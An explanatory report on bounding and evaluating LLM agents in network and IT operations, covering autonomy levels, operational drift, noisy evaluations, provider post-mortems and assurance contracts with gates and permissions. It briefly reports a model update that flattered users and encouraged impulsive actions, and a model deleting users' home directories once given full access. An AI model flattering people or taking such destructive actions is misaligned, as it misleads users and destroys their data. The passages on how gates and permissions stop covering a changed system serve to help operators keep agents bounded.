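# Bounding and evaluating LLM agents under operational drift in network and IT operations

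## What do LLM agents do in network and IT operations, and what is operational drift?

Network operations (NetOps) is the work of running communication networks: configuring routers and firewalls, monitoring traffic, finding faults and making changes. IT operations is the equivalent work for computer services, such as company email or an online shop's checkout. AIOps, a term that the research firm Gartner introduced, means using artificial intelligence to run such services. According to *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), AIOps covers detecting incidents, predicting failures, finding root causes and automating the response. An incident is an event that degrades a service or takes it down, and its root cause is the fault behind the symptoms.

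Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, describe how operations work moved from manual intervention to hand-written rules, then to machine learning, and most recently to agents. An operational agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, that uses tools to carry out a multi-step operations task. It can query a store of measurements, read the result, choose the next query, and eventually propose or make a change. Wang and colleagues call the use of agents to maintain other systems AgenticOps, and the maintenance of the agents themselves AgentOps. An agent that has been in service for a few months needs both, because the systems it maintains have changed since anyone tested it, and the agent may have changed too.

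### A slow checkout

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM agents in network and IT operations, uses an incident that shows most of the working parts of such agents. A service slows down after a routine deployment, the release of a new version of its software. If the service were an online shop's checkout, for example, an alert would report that purchases now take longer than the company's target.

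The agent starts by looking up what changed recently and which team owns the checkout. It then queries the telemetry, the measurements that a system emits while it runs. Metrics are numbers over time, such as response times. They are easy to collect, but quite different faults can produce the same curve. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they work. They are detailed, but their format is irregular. Traces follow a single purchase through the programs that handle it. Complete traces would be excellent evidence, but systems rarely record them.

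For example, the traces may show that the slow purchases all wait on a new call to a discount service. The agent may also retrieve a runbook, a written procedure for handling a known kind of fault, and compare the symptoms with it. The agent then proposes switching off the new feature. This is a small rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change.

The proposal now enters change control, the rules and approvals that determine who may alter a live system and when. It must pass gates, which are checks outside the model. One gate compares the proposal with company policy, and another tests invariants, properties that must always hold, such as the payment database being unreachable from the public internet. If the proposal passes, a canary rollout applies the change to a few servers and extends it to more only while the measurements stay healthy. If they worsen, the system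 returns to its earlier state.

It makes sense to suspect a recent deployment first. Slack's *Deploy Safety*, an engineering post from October 2025, attributes 73% of the company's customer-facing incidents to its own changes, particularly code deployments. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of outage reviews from 2010 to 2017, new software releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes another 31%. Cloudflare, which runs a large network, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. Its *Code Orange* describes more than two quarters of engineering work that followed, and safer configuration changes were a main part of it. But a company that deploys forty times a day always has a recent deployment, so an agent that always blames the deployment will often be right without having diagnosed anything.

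Written material also varies in reliability, and Bilal and colleagues sort it by how far an agent should trust it. Machine-readable policies and signed configuration records are authoritative, runbooks and tickets are advisory, and chat messages or log text that a customer can influence are untrusted. An agent may use untrusted text to form a hypothesis, but it should never make a change based on that text without independent checks. Documents can also go out of date. A runbook that was correct in January may describe the checkout as it was before a discount service was added.

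### Operations as a control loop

Operators in this incident see a graph of response times, some log lines and a few traces, but not the fault itself. When they act, they change what they were trying to measure. Bilal and colleagues model this as a control loop. Let $x_t$ be the true state of the network and its services at time $t$, $o_t$ what the tools show of that state, and $a_t$ the action. The next state has probability $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$ given the current state and action, and what the tools show has probability $O(o_t \mid x_t)$ given the current state. The action must be one that autonomy level $k$ permits, written $a_t \in \mathcal{A}_k$.

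A level $\mathcal{A}_k$ consists of the read tools $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}$ and write tools $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}$ that an agent may use, and the gates $\mathcal{G}_k$ that it cannot bypass.

(The notation is a little loose, since a triple of tools and gates is not a set of actions. The expression $a_t \in \mathcal{A}_k$ is easiest to read as "an action that these tools can perform and these gates allow".) Bilal and colleagues offer the equations as a shared vocabulary and prove no theorems with them.

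The same vocabulary has a term for the gap between the state that people intended and the state that exists:

$$\Delta_t = d(x_t^{\text{desired}},\ x_t^{\text{realised}}).$$

The distance $d$ can simply record whether an invariant is broken, or it can count the policy clauses that the live system violates. The evidence trace $E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n))$ records each of the agent's tool calls $\tau_i$ and its output $y_i$, in order. A reviewer can use the trace to check whether the agent looked at the discount service before blaming it.

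Many problems arise in $O$. The agent can observe $x_t$ only through its tools, and a faulty tool and a faulty service can give it the same $o_t$. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) altered the log-reading tool in AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test environment that deploys small cloud services and injects faults into them. The altered tool returned an empty string and no error message, which can look to an agent just like a service that has logged nothing. A standard agent located the faulty component in 11.1% of attempts with the broken tool and 22.2% with a working one. The size of the drop is uncertain because each task ran only five times and the agent did poorly even with the working tool.

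### Four levels of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much authority the surrounding system gives them. The same LLM can therefore be at the lowest level in one company and at the highest in another.

| Level | What the agent may do | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Read, search and summarise | Summarises the alert and finds the relevant page of the runbook |
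| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries and form hypotheses | Compares traces and reports the discount service as the likely cause, with the evidence |
| Planner–executor | Also propose changes and carry out a limited, approved set of them | Drafts the switch-off with a rollback plan, and applies it to a few servers once the gates allow |
| Closed-loop controller | Read and act continuously inside a narrow set of actions | Watches response times day and night, switches off an offending feature and confirms the recovery without asking anyone |

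Xpert, which drafts telemetry queries from incident descriptions, is an analyst in this scheme. Sarda and colleagues built a system that is closer to a planner–executor. It writes repair scripts for faulty services and runs them in an experimental setting.

The kind of damage an agent can do changes as its autonomy increases. A poor copilot wastes time. A poor analyst gives a coherent explanation that only loosely matches the system, and a tired engineer may believe it. From the planner–executor level on, the agent itself can cause an outage. Muhammad Bilal points out in *Why LLM-based Agents Matter for Network Operations and AIOps* that some actions are safe to suggest but unsafe to execute at a given moment, because the evidence behind a suggestion may be stale or incomplete. For example, switching off the discounts is a sensible idea at three in the morning but perhaps a terrible one ten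 minutes into an advertised sale.

### What counts as operational drift

Operational drift is change over time in the agent, or in the managed system and its data, documents, tools or rules, that can invalidate an earlier test or limit. In the control loop's equations, fixed rules determine how the system responds to actions ($P$) and what the tools report about it ($O$). Under drift, these rules vary with time and become $P_t$ and $O_t$. For example, if engineers add a cache to the checkout, $P$ changes because a restart now has different effects. Renaming a field in the logs changes $O$, since the same fault now looks different. The tools and gates in $\mathcal{A}_k$ can also change, as can the agent when a provider updates the model or someone edits its instructions.

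Rising traffic at noon, by contrast, is an ordinary change in $x_t$, and a decent test should have covered it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since one could include the log format in $x_t$ and say that the rules never change. In practice, it depends on whether the earlier test or limit relied on what changed.

Configuration drift is narrower than operational drift. Many companies describe the intended state of their servers in files, and a tool such as Terraform builds what the files describe, a practice called infrastructure as code. Abuzakuk and colleagues define configuration drift as the divergence of the deployed system from that description. It can happen when an engineer makes an emergency repair by hand and never updates the file, or when a bug in the provisioning software leaves a permission half applied. In the notation above, $\Delta_t$ has then risen above zero. But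 operational drift can occur even when $\Delta_t$ is zero. If a team upgrades its logging software on purpose, records the upgrade and installs it correctly, the system still matches its description, but an agent that relied on the old log lines may now miss the fault. The two kinds of drift can also occur together. Abuzakuk and colleagues note that a subtle configuration drift might disable an agent's log-reading tool while direct access to the log files still works.

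Concept drift is a term from machine learning, where $X$ stands for the inputs of a predictor and $y$ for the answer it should give. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it as a change in their joint probability,

$$P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y),$$

and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) has essentially the same definition over a longer window. (This $P$ is a plain probability, unrelated to the transition rule of the control loop.) Because $P_t(X,y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(y \mid X)$, the change can come in through the inputs, through the relation between inputs and answer, or through both at once. Take a program that predicts the cause of slow checkouts from telemetry. A holiday sale alters the inputs. If a timeout message meant a full disk before an upgrade and means an overloaded discount service after it, the relation has altered, and what the program learned from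 old incidents is now wrong.

Operations data drifts constantly. *McUDI* (2024) lists user workloads and hardware or software upgrades as causes, and the drift leads to errors in programs that predict disk and computing job failures. Much of what researchers know about drift in operations comes from such predictors. An agent differs from them because it partly determines its own input by choosing its queries, and because it calls tools and takes actions that the pair $(X, y)$ leaves out. If a company widens the agent's permissions or the vendor replaces the model, last month's test may no longer show how the agent will behave, even if $P(X,y)$ is unchanged. Concept drift is therefore one part of operational drift.

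Random variation can also be mistaken for drift, because the same agent may respond differently to the same incident twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on 500 programming tasks, using three models, two software harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Each combination was run ten times without changes, for 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks solved still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within a combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the hardware can still differ between runs. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and end in different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but only 15.5% of tasks in five attempts out of five.

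Single tasks can swing much further. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. These are coding and office tasks, and the exact figures probably do not carry over to network faults. Even so, a fall from 62% in March to 59% in June is no evidence of drift on its own. To show up in scores at all, drift has to move the distribution of results, and seeing that takes repeated runs. (In *Agent Drift* (2026) the word has yet another sense, the decay of behaviour over long interactions among agents, for which the evidence is a simulation.)

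### Bounding and evaluating

A company that wants to put an agent in charge of the checkout needs to bound it, which means guaranteeing that it cannot take certain actions, whatever text it reads or produces. The company also needs to evaluate the agent, which means knowing how well it does the things it is allowed to do. Bilal and colleagues describe today's agents as "still difficult to bound, hard to evaluate under realistic drift".

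A bound is a claim about every case, such as that no sequence of tool calls lets the agent expose the payment database, so one counterexample refutes it. An evaluation estimates how often the agent succeeds or fails, and a single failure does very little to refute that estimate. Neither can replace the other, because an agent that refuses every request stays within its bounds but is useless, and an agent that is right 95% of the time but has unrestricted access to the servers can do a great deal of harm in the remaining 5%.

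An agent's permissions and test results both reflect people's judgments about a system at one time, and the system then changes. Suppose that in March a team lets the agent roll back the checkout service on its own, because the service shares no data with others and the agent found the right cause in 80 of 100 replayed incidents. In these replays, the agent works from recorded data of past incidents and its actions are simulated. In May, engineers move customers' loyalty points into the checkout's database. The permission has not changed, but a rollback can now erase the points. In June the log format changes, so the test result describes the system as it was before the change. Nobody has broken a rule, and neither the permission file nor the test report shows the problem.

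### How far the direct evidence reaches

Bilal and colleagues asked whether assurance grows with the authority given to agents, and their counts give a fair idea of how much direct research exists. They searched 16 families of sources, including academic databases, standards bodies and project pages, for work from January 2020 to 28 August 2026, and kept older foundational work. The search produced 4,886 records. Removing duplicates left 2,914, and screening titles and abstracts left 595, of which ten were not available in enough detail. They excluded 394 of the 585 full texts. The remaining 191 are six earlier surveys, used for comparison, and an evidence base of 185 records. The June 2026 version of the evidence base had 181 records; an audit then removed 14 and a later search added 18.

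Only 28 of the 185 sources study an LLM directly on a network or IT operations task. Another 95 cover operational techniques that need not involve an LLM, such as programs that verify network configurations. Of the rest, 53 come from other fields and nine are standards or official guidance. Bilal and colleagues limit what they conclude from each group. For example, they don't treat evidence that a network verifier works as proof that any agent has used one successfully.

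Of the 28 studies, eight are benchmarks or similar task studies, four are models or frameworks that others could build on, and three are safety evaluations. The other 13 are operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner–executors. None demonstrates broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Seven of the 13 have evidence from production or real operational cases, but these are mostly at the lower levels, and four of the five planner–executors have results only from controlled settings. None of the 13 studies tests the whole chain of the checkout incident, from proposal through independent verification and execution to a complete rollback.

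These counts should be read with some caution. The five authors did not screen and code the records independently of one another, measure their agreement or register a protocol in advance, so a borderline system could belong a level higher or lower than they placed it. Only five of the 185 records date from 2026, which is few for a field whose models change every few months. Companies also describe some of their agents only in engineering posts, or not at all, so some companies may well be running closed-loop agents without a public, independently checked account of how they behave.

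## What changes after an agent has been tested?

In the checkout example, the loyalty points made the March permission unsafe and the new log format made the March test result obsolete. Both were changes to the system that the agent looks after, but the agent itself can also change. Its model, instructions and supporting software are updated separately, and the operator may not hear about the updates.

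### Changes in the managed system

The most visible changes are to services and the connections between them. Bilal and colleagues say operations work keeps growing partly because of the pace of deployments, policy edits and changes to topology (the map of which routers connect to which, or which services call which). Suppose a branch office has two links to the company network when a team tests its agent, and the team allows the agent to restart a faulty router on either link. A restart does no harm, because traffic takes the other link. If the company later cancels one link, $P$ in the control loop changes, and restarting the router on the remaining link cuts off the office.

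Growing traffic can push a system into conditions that no test covered. A checkout service that handles 200 purchases a minute may recover from a restart within seconds. At 2,000 a minute, the same restart may cause the database to fail, because the servers restart with empty caches and send it too many queries.

The mix of faults shifts as engineers fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones. If 40% of the test incidents were full disks and the company then moves to storage that grows automatically, the agent's overall score is still an average over the old mix.

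A renamed log field can hide a fault, and so can missing telemetry, which is harder to notice. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces because storing all of them is expensive. Suppose a fault hits 20 purchases an hour. A company that keeps one trace in ten will record about two of these purchases an hour. If it cuts the sample to one in a hundred, it will record about one every five hours, and an agent that searches the last hour of traces will usually find no sign of the fault.

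Runbooks and ownership records go stale because people often update them long after changing the systems, or never. After a reorganisation, an agent may correctly diagnose a fault in the discount service and then alert a team that no longer runs it. Bilal and colleagues observe that the information operators need often exists but is hard to find, partly because names are inconsistent and records are scattered. If the discount service is now called "offers", a search under the old name will return only old documents.

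When a tool's interface changes, the best outcome is an error message. A changed default is worse because calls still succeed. If a metrics tool starts returning the last five minutes of data by default instead of the last hour, an agent comparing response times before and after a deployment may see only the period after it.

Permissions and policies change too. A company that forbids rollbacks during sales takes away an action the agent may have relied on in most of its tests. Wider permissions let the same mistakes do more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model would try to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, in order to create a temporary folder, and delete the home directory by mistake. This happened mostly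 when users had given the model full access and turned off the sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch. If a team tests an agent inside a sandbox and later removes the sandbox, the same behavior may therefore have much worse results.

### Three statistical forms of drift

Several of these changes affect how symptoms relate to faults. The joint probability of symptoms $X$ and fault $y$ also splits the other way round, starting from the fault:

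$$P(X,y) = P(X)\,P(y \mid X) = P(y)\,P(X \mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so $P(X)$ is different, but each symptom still means the same thing, so $P(y \mid X)$ is unchanged. Suppose an agent diagnoses 95% of incidents correctly in ordinary traffic and 60% during sales, when many graphs look unusual at once. If 10% of incidents happen during sales, the agent is right 91.5% of the time overall. If that share grows to 50%, the agent is right 77.5% of the time. Overall accuracy falls because more incidents happen during sales, even though the agent's accuracy on each kind of incident is the same as before.

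In label shift, the frequency of each fault changes, so $P(y)$ is different, but each fault still produces the same symptoms, so $P(X \mid y)$ is the same. Suppose purchases are slow and the logs contain no error message. This happens in 90% of incidents with a full disk and in 30% of incidents with an overloaded discount service. If full disks cause 60% of incidents and the discount service causes the other 40%, then

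$$P(\text{disk} \mid \text{no error}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.82.$$

The disk is a good guess before a storage upgrade. After the upgrade, full disks cause only 10% of incidents, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.25 that a full disk is the cause, so the agent should suspect the discount service first.

In concept shift, the same symptom comes to indicate a different fault. For example, the checkout's timeout message might once have indicated a full disk but now indicate an overloaded discount service, so clearing the disk no longer helps.

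Only concept shift can make a diagnosis rule wrong if the rule was correct in every case before. Take the rule "this message means a full disk", and suppose that it has never failed, so $P(\text{disk} \mid \text{message}) = 1$. Covariate shift leaves this probability alone by definition. Label shift leaves it alone too, because a rule that never fails requires that no other fault produces the message, and making the other faults more common does not change which messages they produce. The rule fails only once some other fault starts to produce the message. (A fault that has never occurred before can do this as well, and it belongs under concept shift.)

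Few diagnosis rules are this certain. Most only identify the likeliest fault, like blaming the disk when there is no error message, and label shift alone can make them unreliable. An agent is protected by a query whose result only one fault could produce, such as a direct reading of the free disk space. An agent that runs this query will notice the storage upgrade, whereas one that relies on its record of past incidents will keep blaming the disk. In practice, the three forms also tend to occur together, because companies often upgrade their systems just before a big sale.

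### What drift did to earlier operations models

Engineers dealt with drift in programs that learn from telemetry long before LLM agents. An anomaly detector, for example, learns what normal measurements look like and raises an alarm when new ones differ. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors that were never updated with detectors that were retrained regularly. The data were 67 series of hourly measurements of Yahoo's internet traffic, each one to two months long, and 17 series of server measurements from Amazon's cloud, taken every five minutes for between 5 and 17 days. The detectors were trained on the first half of each series and tested on the second. The retrained detectors were updated weekly on the Yahoo data and daily on the Amazon data, using either all the data so far or a sliding window, which drops the oldest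 data as new data comes in.

Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of anomalies that the detector finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table gives the average F1 score for each of the three retrained detectors. LSTM-AE is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. SR splits a series into frequencies and looks for points that stand out, and SR-CNN adds a neural network to SR.

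| Detector and data | Never retrained | Retrained on all data so far | Retrained on a sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE, Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| LSTM-AE, Amazon | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SR, Yahoo | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SR-CNN, Yahoo | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| SR-CNN, Amazon | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Retraining improved LSTM-AE on both data sets, most of all with the sliding window. The window keeps the amount of training data constant, so the gain must come from newer data. On the Yahoo data, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.46 and recall from 0.49 to 0.59. The same window made SR worse, perhaps because a shorter history contains less information about frequencies.

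These results show a gap between maintained and neglected detectors after a few days or weeks. They do not show how fast a neglected detector decays, because the scores are averages over the whole test period. The detectors were also not very good to begin with, and other researchers have criticised the labels in both data sets.

The largest effect in the study came from splitting up the test data, not from drift. When SR-CNN received the test half in pieces of a week or a day instead of all at once, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.14 on the Yahoo data and from 0.82 to 0.05 on the Amazon data. The detector and the measurements were the same in both cases, and the smaller pieces are closer to how a company would use the detector.

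The main evidence on programs that predict failures comes from Lyu and colleagues. According to Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, two of these studies, both from 2021, found that regularly updated models predicted failures better over time than models that were never updated. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* describes another study, in which Lyu and colleagues tracked a model's errors and retrained it whenever the errors rose significantly. This method requires knowing which predictions were wrong, and in many companies an engineer can only find that out by tracing each failure to its root cause.

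This line of research also depends on very few data sets. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* identifies only three public ones for failure prediction. One covers disks at the storage company Backblaze, from which the study uses 12 months of data from 2015. The others cover computing jobs at Google over 29 days in May 2011 and at Alibaba over two months in 2020. Failures make up 0.05% of the disk samples, 1.5% of the Google jobs and 34.5% of the Alibaba jobs, so a predictor calibrated to the failure rate in one of these systems would be badly wrong about how often failures occur in another.

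Not all of this applies to LLM agents. A detector that isn't retrained keeps using the patterns of normal traffic it learned weeks ago. An LLM usually hasn't been trained on the company's telemetry, and it reads current measurements whenever it makes a query, so it may adapt to a new normal without retraining. The F1 scores above therefore don't show how quickly an agent will become outdated. An agent's instructions, notes and retrieved documents are more likely to be what goes out of date.

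The work of labeling carries over to agents, since someone still has to find the true cause before anyone can say whether the agent was right. The time scale carries over too, because agents now maintain the same kinds of systems that changed within days or weeks. Agents can also inherit the old problem directly, because in many companies an anomaly detector raises the alert that starts an agent's investigation, and a neglected detector will make the agent investigate incidents that never happened.

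### Changes in the agent

A trained detector is more or less one file, but an agent has many parts that can change separately. The most obvious one is the model. Teams usually write an agent's instructions by trial and error with one model, and a new version may respond to them differently. For example, a team might have added "always check the latest deployment first" because the old model often overlooked recent deployments. A new model that follows instructions more strictly may check the deployment, find something suspicious and stop investigating.

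The agent's instructions, or prompt, also change. People add a line after each incident, and these lines can interact. An instruction to write shorter reports may also shorten the reasoning that led the agent to the right diagnosis.

Many agents have a memory, which holds notes or procedures from earlier incidents. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of stored procedures for agents, call such a procedure a skill and define it as

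$$S = (C, \pi, T, R).$$

Here $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ is the condition for stopping, and $R$ is the name and format by which the agent calls it. This definition helps show which part of a skill drift can break. Take a skill that applies when the checkout's memory is nearly full ($C$), restarts the service ($\pi$) and stops when memory use falls below 50% ($T$). If a new version of the checkout normally uses 60% of its memory, $T$ never becomes true, and the agent may restart a healthy service again and again.

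A skill's effect also depends on who wrote it. On SkillsBench, a benchmark cited by Jiang and colleagues, skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points, because they contained incorrect or overly specific advice. That drop is small, and the tasks were not operations incidents, but the result gives a company little reason to expect that an agent will keep its own procedures up to date.

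Retrieved documents can mislead an agent even when every one of them is correct. Suppose an agent reads the five documents that best match an incident. If engineers file 40 reports on similar outages, these can push the right runbook down to sixth place, where the agent won't read it. The search method can change too. Many search tools turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. If a company replaces the program that computes the embeddings, the same query may return different documents. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar about running agents, lists embedding drift among the problems that can lead to significant errors.

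The last part is the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and controls which text the model sees. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing the harness on a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output text.

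OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, and puzzle games differ from outages. But an agent investigating an outage also has to remember what it has ruled out, so a harness update that shortens its record could plausibly do as much harm as a switch to a weaker model.

### When a provider changes the agent

Most companies rent access to LLMs from a provider, which keeps changing both the models and the systems that run them. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), for instance, describes optimisations at every major layer of the stack. Customers rarely notice such changes, but in 2025 and 2026 several went wrong badly enough for providers to publish post-mortems.

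In one case, the model itself changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

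ChatGPT is not an operations agent, but sycophancy would be a serious fault in one, because a useful agent disagrees when an engineer suggests the wrong cause of an incident.

A provider can also change an agent's behaviour without touching the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three server faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and could remove the most probable next word from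 consideration, depending on irrelevant details such as which operations had run just before.

Even a misrouting rate of 0.8% matters when an agent may call its model dozens of times in one investigation. If each call had been misrouted independently, an investigation with 30 calls would have had a $1 - 0.992^{30}$, or 21%, chance of at least one bad answer. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Fewer investigations would then have been affected, but each of those would have been affected repeatedly. This is bad for operators because a test can run entirely on healthy servers while a real investigation the same night is sent to faulty ones.

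Anthropic gives several reasons why its own evaluations missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

In a later case, the problem was the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) discusses complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It told users inside the product, but most kept the new default, and after complaints Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

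On 26 March, Anthropic introduced an efficiency measure meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude increasingly lost track of why it had done things. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. An operations agent that proposes a rollback at night may well wait over an hour for approval, and with this bug it would have returned to the incident without most of its reasoning.

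On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A company that ran its own test once before the change and once after would probably have missed a drop of this size, because in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated runs of the same coding agent under the same conditions differed by about as much.

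These changes affected Claude Code, the desktop agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents. They did not affect the API, through which programs call the model directly, so a company that had written its own harness would have avoided all three changes. The server faults of 2025 would still have affected that company, since they hit API customers who had changed nothing, and asking for a fixed version of the model would not have helped. In the notice for its October 2026 webinar, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, incident.io, which sells incident-management software, describes the result as internal incidents that nobody has a runbook for.

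Complaints about a declining agent can have several small causes. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's programming agent Codex was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that a week of full-time investigation had found no single large problem. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also compared the exact input the model had received over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of its tools, which made no difference. Part of the change came from users, who had connected more and more tools to the agent, while the team's evaluations favoured simple setups.

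These accounts come from the companies responsible for the faults, and they concern chat and programming. None includes measurements of how the faults affected an agent diagnosing outages. They do show that a provider's change can alter an agent's behaviour for weeks before the provider can confirm it.

### Drift that the agent causes

An agent that makes repairs changes the system it works on. Suppose a service leaks memory and crashes about once a week, and an agent begins restarting it whenever memory use reaches 80%. The crashes stop, and so do the complaints that might have led someone to fix the leak. When a later release leaks ten times faster, the agent restarts the service several times a day, and each restart interrupts some purchases. The restarts also change the telemetry, which now shows memory use rising and dropping in a regular pattern, and an anomaly detector that retrains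 on recent data will learn this pattern as normal.

An agent can also change its own evidence. If its incident reports go into the archive it searches, an uncorrected wrong diagnosis will turn up as a precedent in the next similar incident. The agent may then cite it with some confidence, and a reviewer who sees that the earlier report reached the same conclusion may not notice that the same agent wrote both reports.

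A new feature can also change how people use an agent. When a Codex session becomes too long for the model, Codex uses compaction so that users can continue without starting again. This encouraged long sessions. Tibo found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and that performance fell with each further compaction in a session.

The change that most easily misleads managers is that staff appear to slow down when an agent takes over easy incidents. Suppose a team handles 100 incidents a month, of which 70 are easy and take 20 minutes each, and 30 are hard and take two hours each. The average is 50 minutes. An agent then takes over 60 of the easy incidents and also needs 20 minutes for each. Staff are left with 10 easy incidents and 30 hard ones, so their average rises to 95 minutes. On a dashboard, they look almost twice as slow as before and the agent looks nearly five times as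 fast as they are, even though staff work at the same speed as before and the agent takes as long as a person on the same incidents.

(The numbers are invented, but the distortion will appear whenever an agent takes mostly easy cases.) The same distortion affects tests of the agent. If the team builds next year's test from incidents that people resolved, the test will consist mainly of hard cases, and an unchanged agent will score lower than it did this year. The agent's success rate may also fall if the company gives it harder work because of its good record. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of incidents on both sides, and one way to get them is to send a random share of the easy incidents to people even after the agent can handle them.

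## Why do limits set on an agent stop matching the system they protect?

Outdated test results mislead the people who rely on them, but an outdated limit can let the agent itself cause an outage even though every check still passes.

### The assurance contract

Operators can limit an agent in several ways at once. Permissions determine which systems it can reach. Typed tools narrow this further by replacing a command line that accepts anything with functions such as "restart one server", which accepts only a server's name. Budgets cap the tool calls, text and time the agent may use on an incident, and the risk it may take. Stop rules make it hand over to a person when, for example, a budget runs out or its observations keep contradicting each other. The gates, approvals and rollback in the checkout incident are also limits.

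Bilal and colleagues combine these limits into what they call an assurance contract. At autonomy level $k$, it is

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k),$$

where $T_k$ stands for the permitted tools, $R_k$ for the evidence the agent must collect before it acts, $G_k$ for the gates, $U_k$ for the rules on rollout, rollback and audit, and $B_k$ for the budgets. A contract for the checkout agent might let it read telemetry and switch off features, and require ten slow traces that all pass through the suspected feature. It might also forbid changes during a sale, start every change on one server, and allow 40 tool calls per incident. An auditor can check afterwards, from the evidence trace and the change records, whether the agent kept to all this.

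The contract is a template for designing and reporting such systems. Bilal and colleagues state that their equations do not imply that anyone has built or tested every part at every level. The contract's sample procedure is certain to end only if its steps keep using up a finite budget. For example, a cap on tool calls would never stop a planner that produces one empty plan after another, because it makes no tool calls.

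Nothing in the contract gives it an expiry date, either, so an agent can go on satisfying every clause after the checkout has changed.

### Gates and permissions that no longer fit

A gate takes a proposed action, the evidence trace, the policies and the invariants, and returns "allow" or "deny". It is sound if it never allows an action that breaks one of the rules it checks. But a gate works on a model of the system, so its soundness extends only as far as that model. Bilal and colleagues note that soundness does not cover state that the model omits, stale evidence, defects in the checker, or failures in the equipment that carries out the change.

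Suppose a gate protects the payment database by rejecting any firewall rule that would let internet traffic reach it. A team later builds a reporting service that copies all payments into a second database every night. If the agent then opens the second database to the internet, the payments become public, because the gate only checks for access to the original database.

An agent's permissions tend to grow even when no one grants new ones. A team might let its agent restart any service in a group called "shop", which contains three services that all tolerate restarts. A year later the group might contain eleven, including one that loses every refund in progress when it restarts. Listing the allowed services by name prevents this, but services can be renamed. A list of allowed services is still much safer than a list of forbidden ones when that happens, because renaming an allowed service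 only stops the agent from repairing it, while renaming a forbidden service lets the agent act on it.

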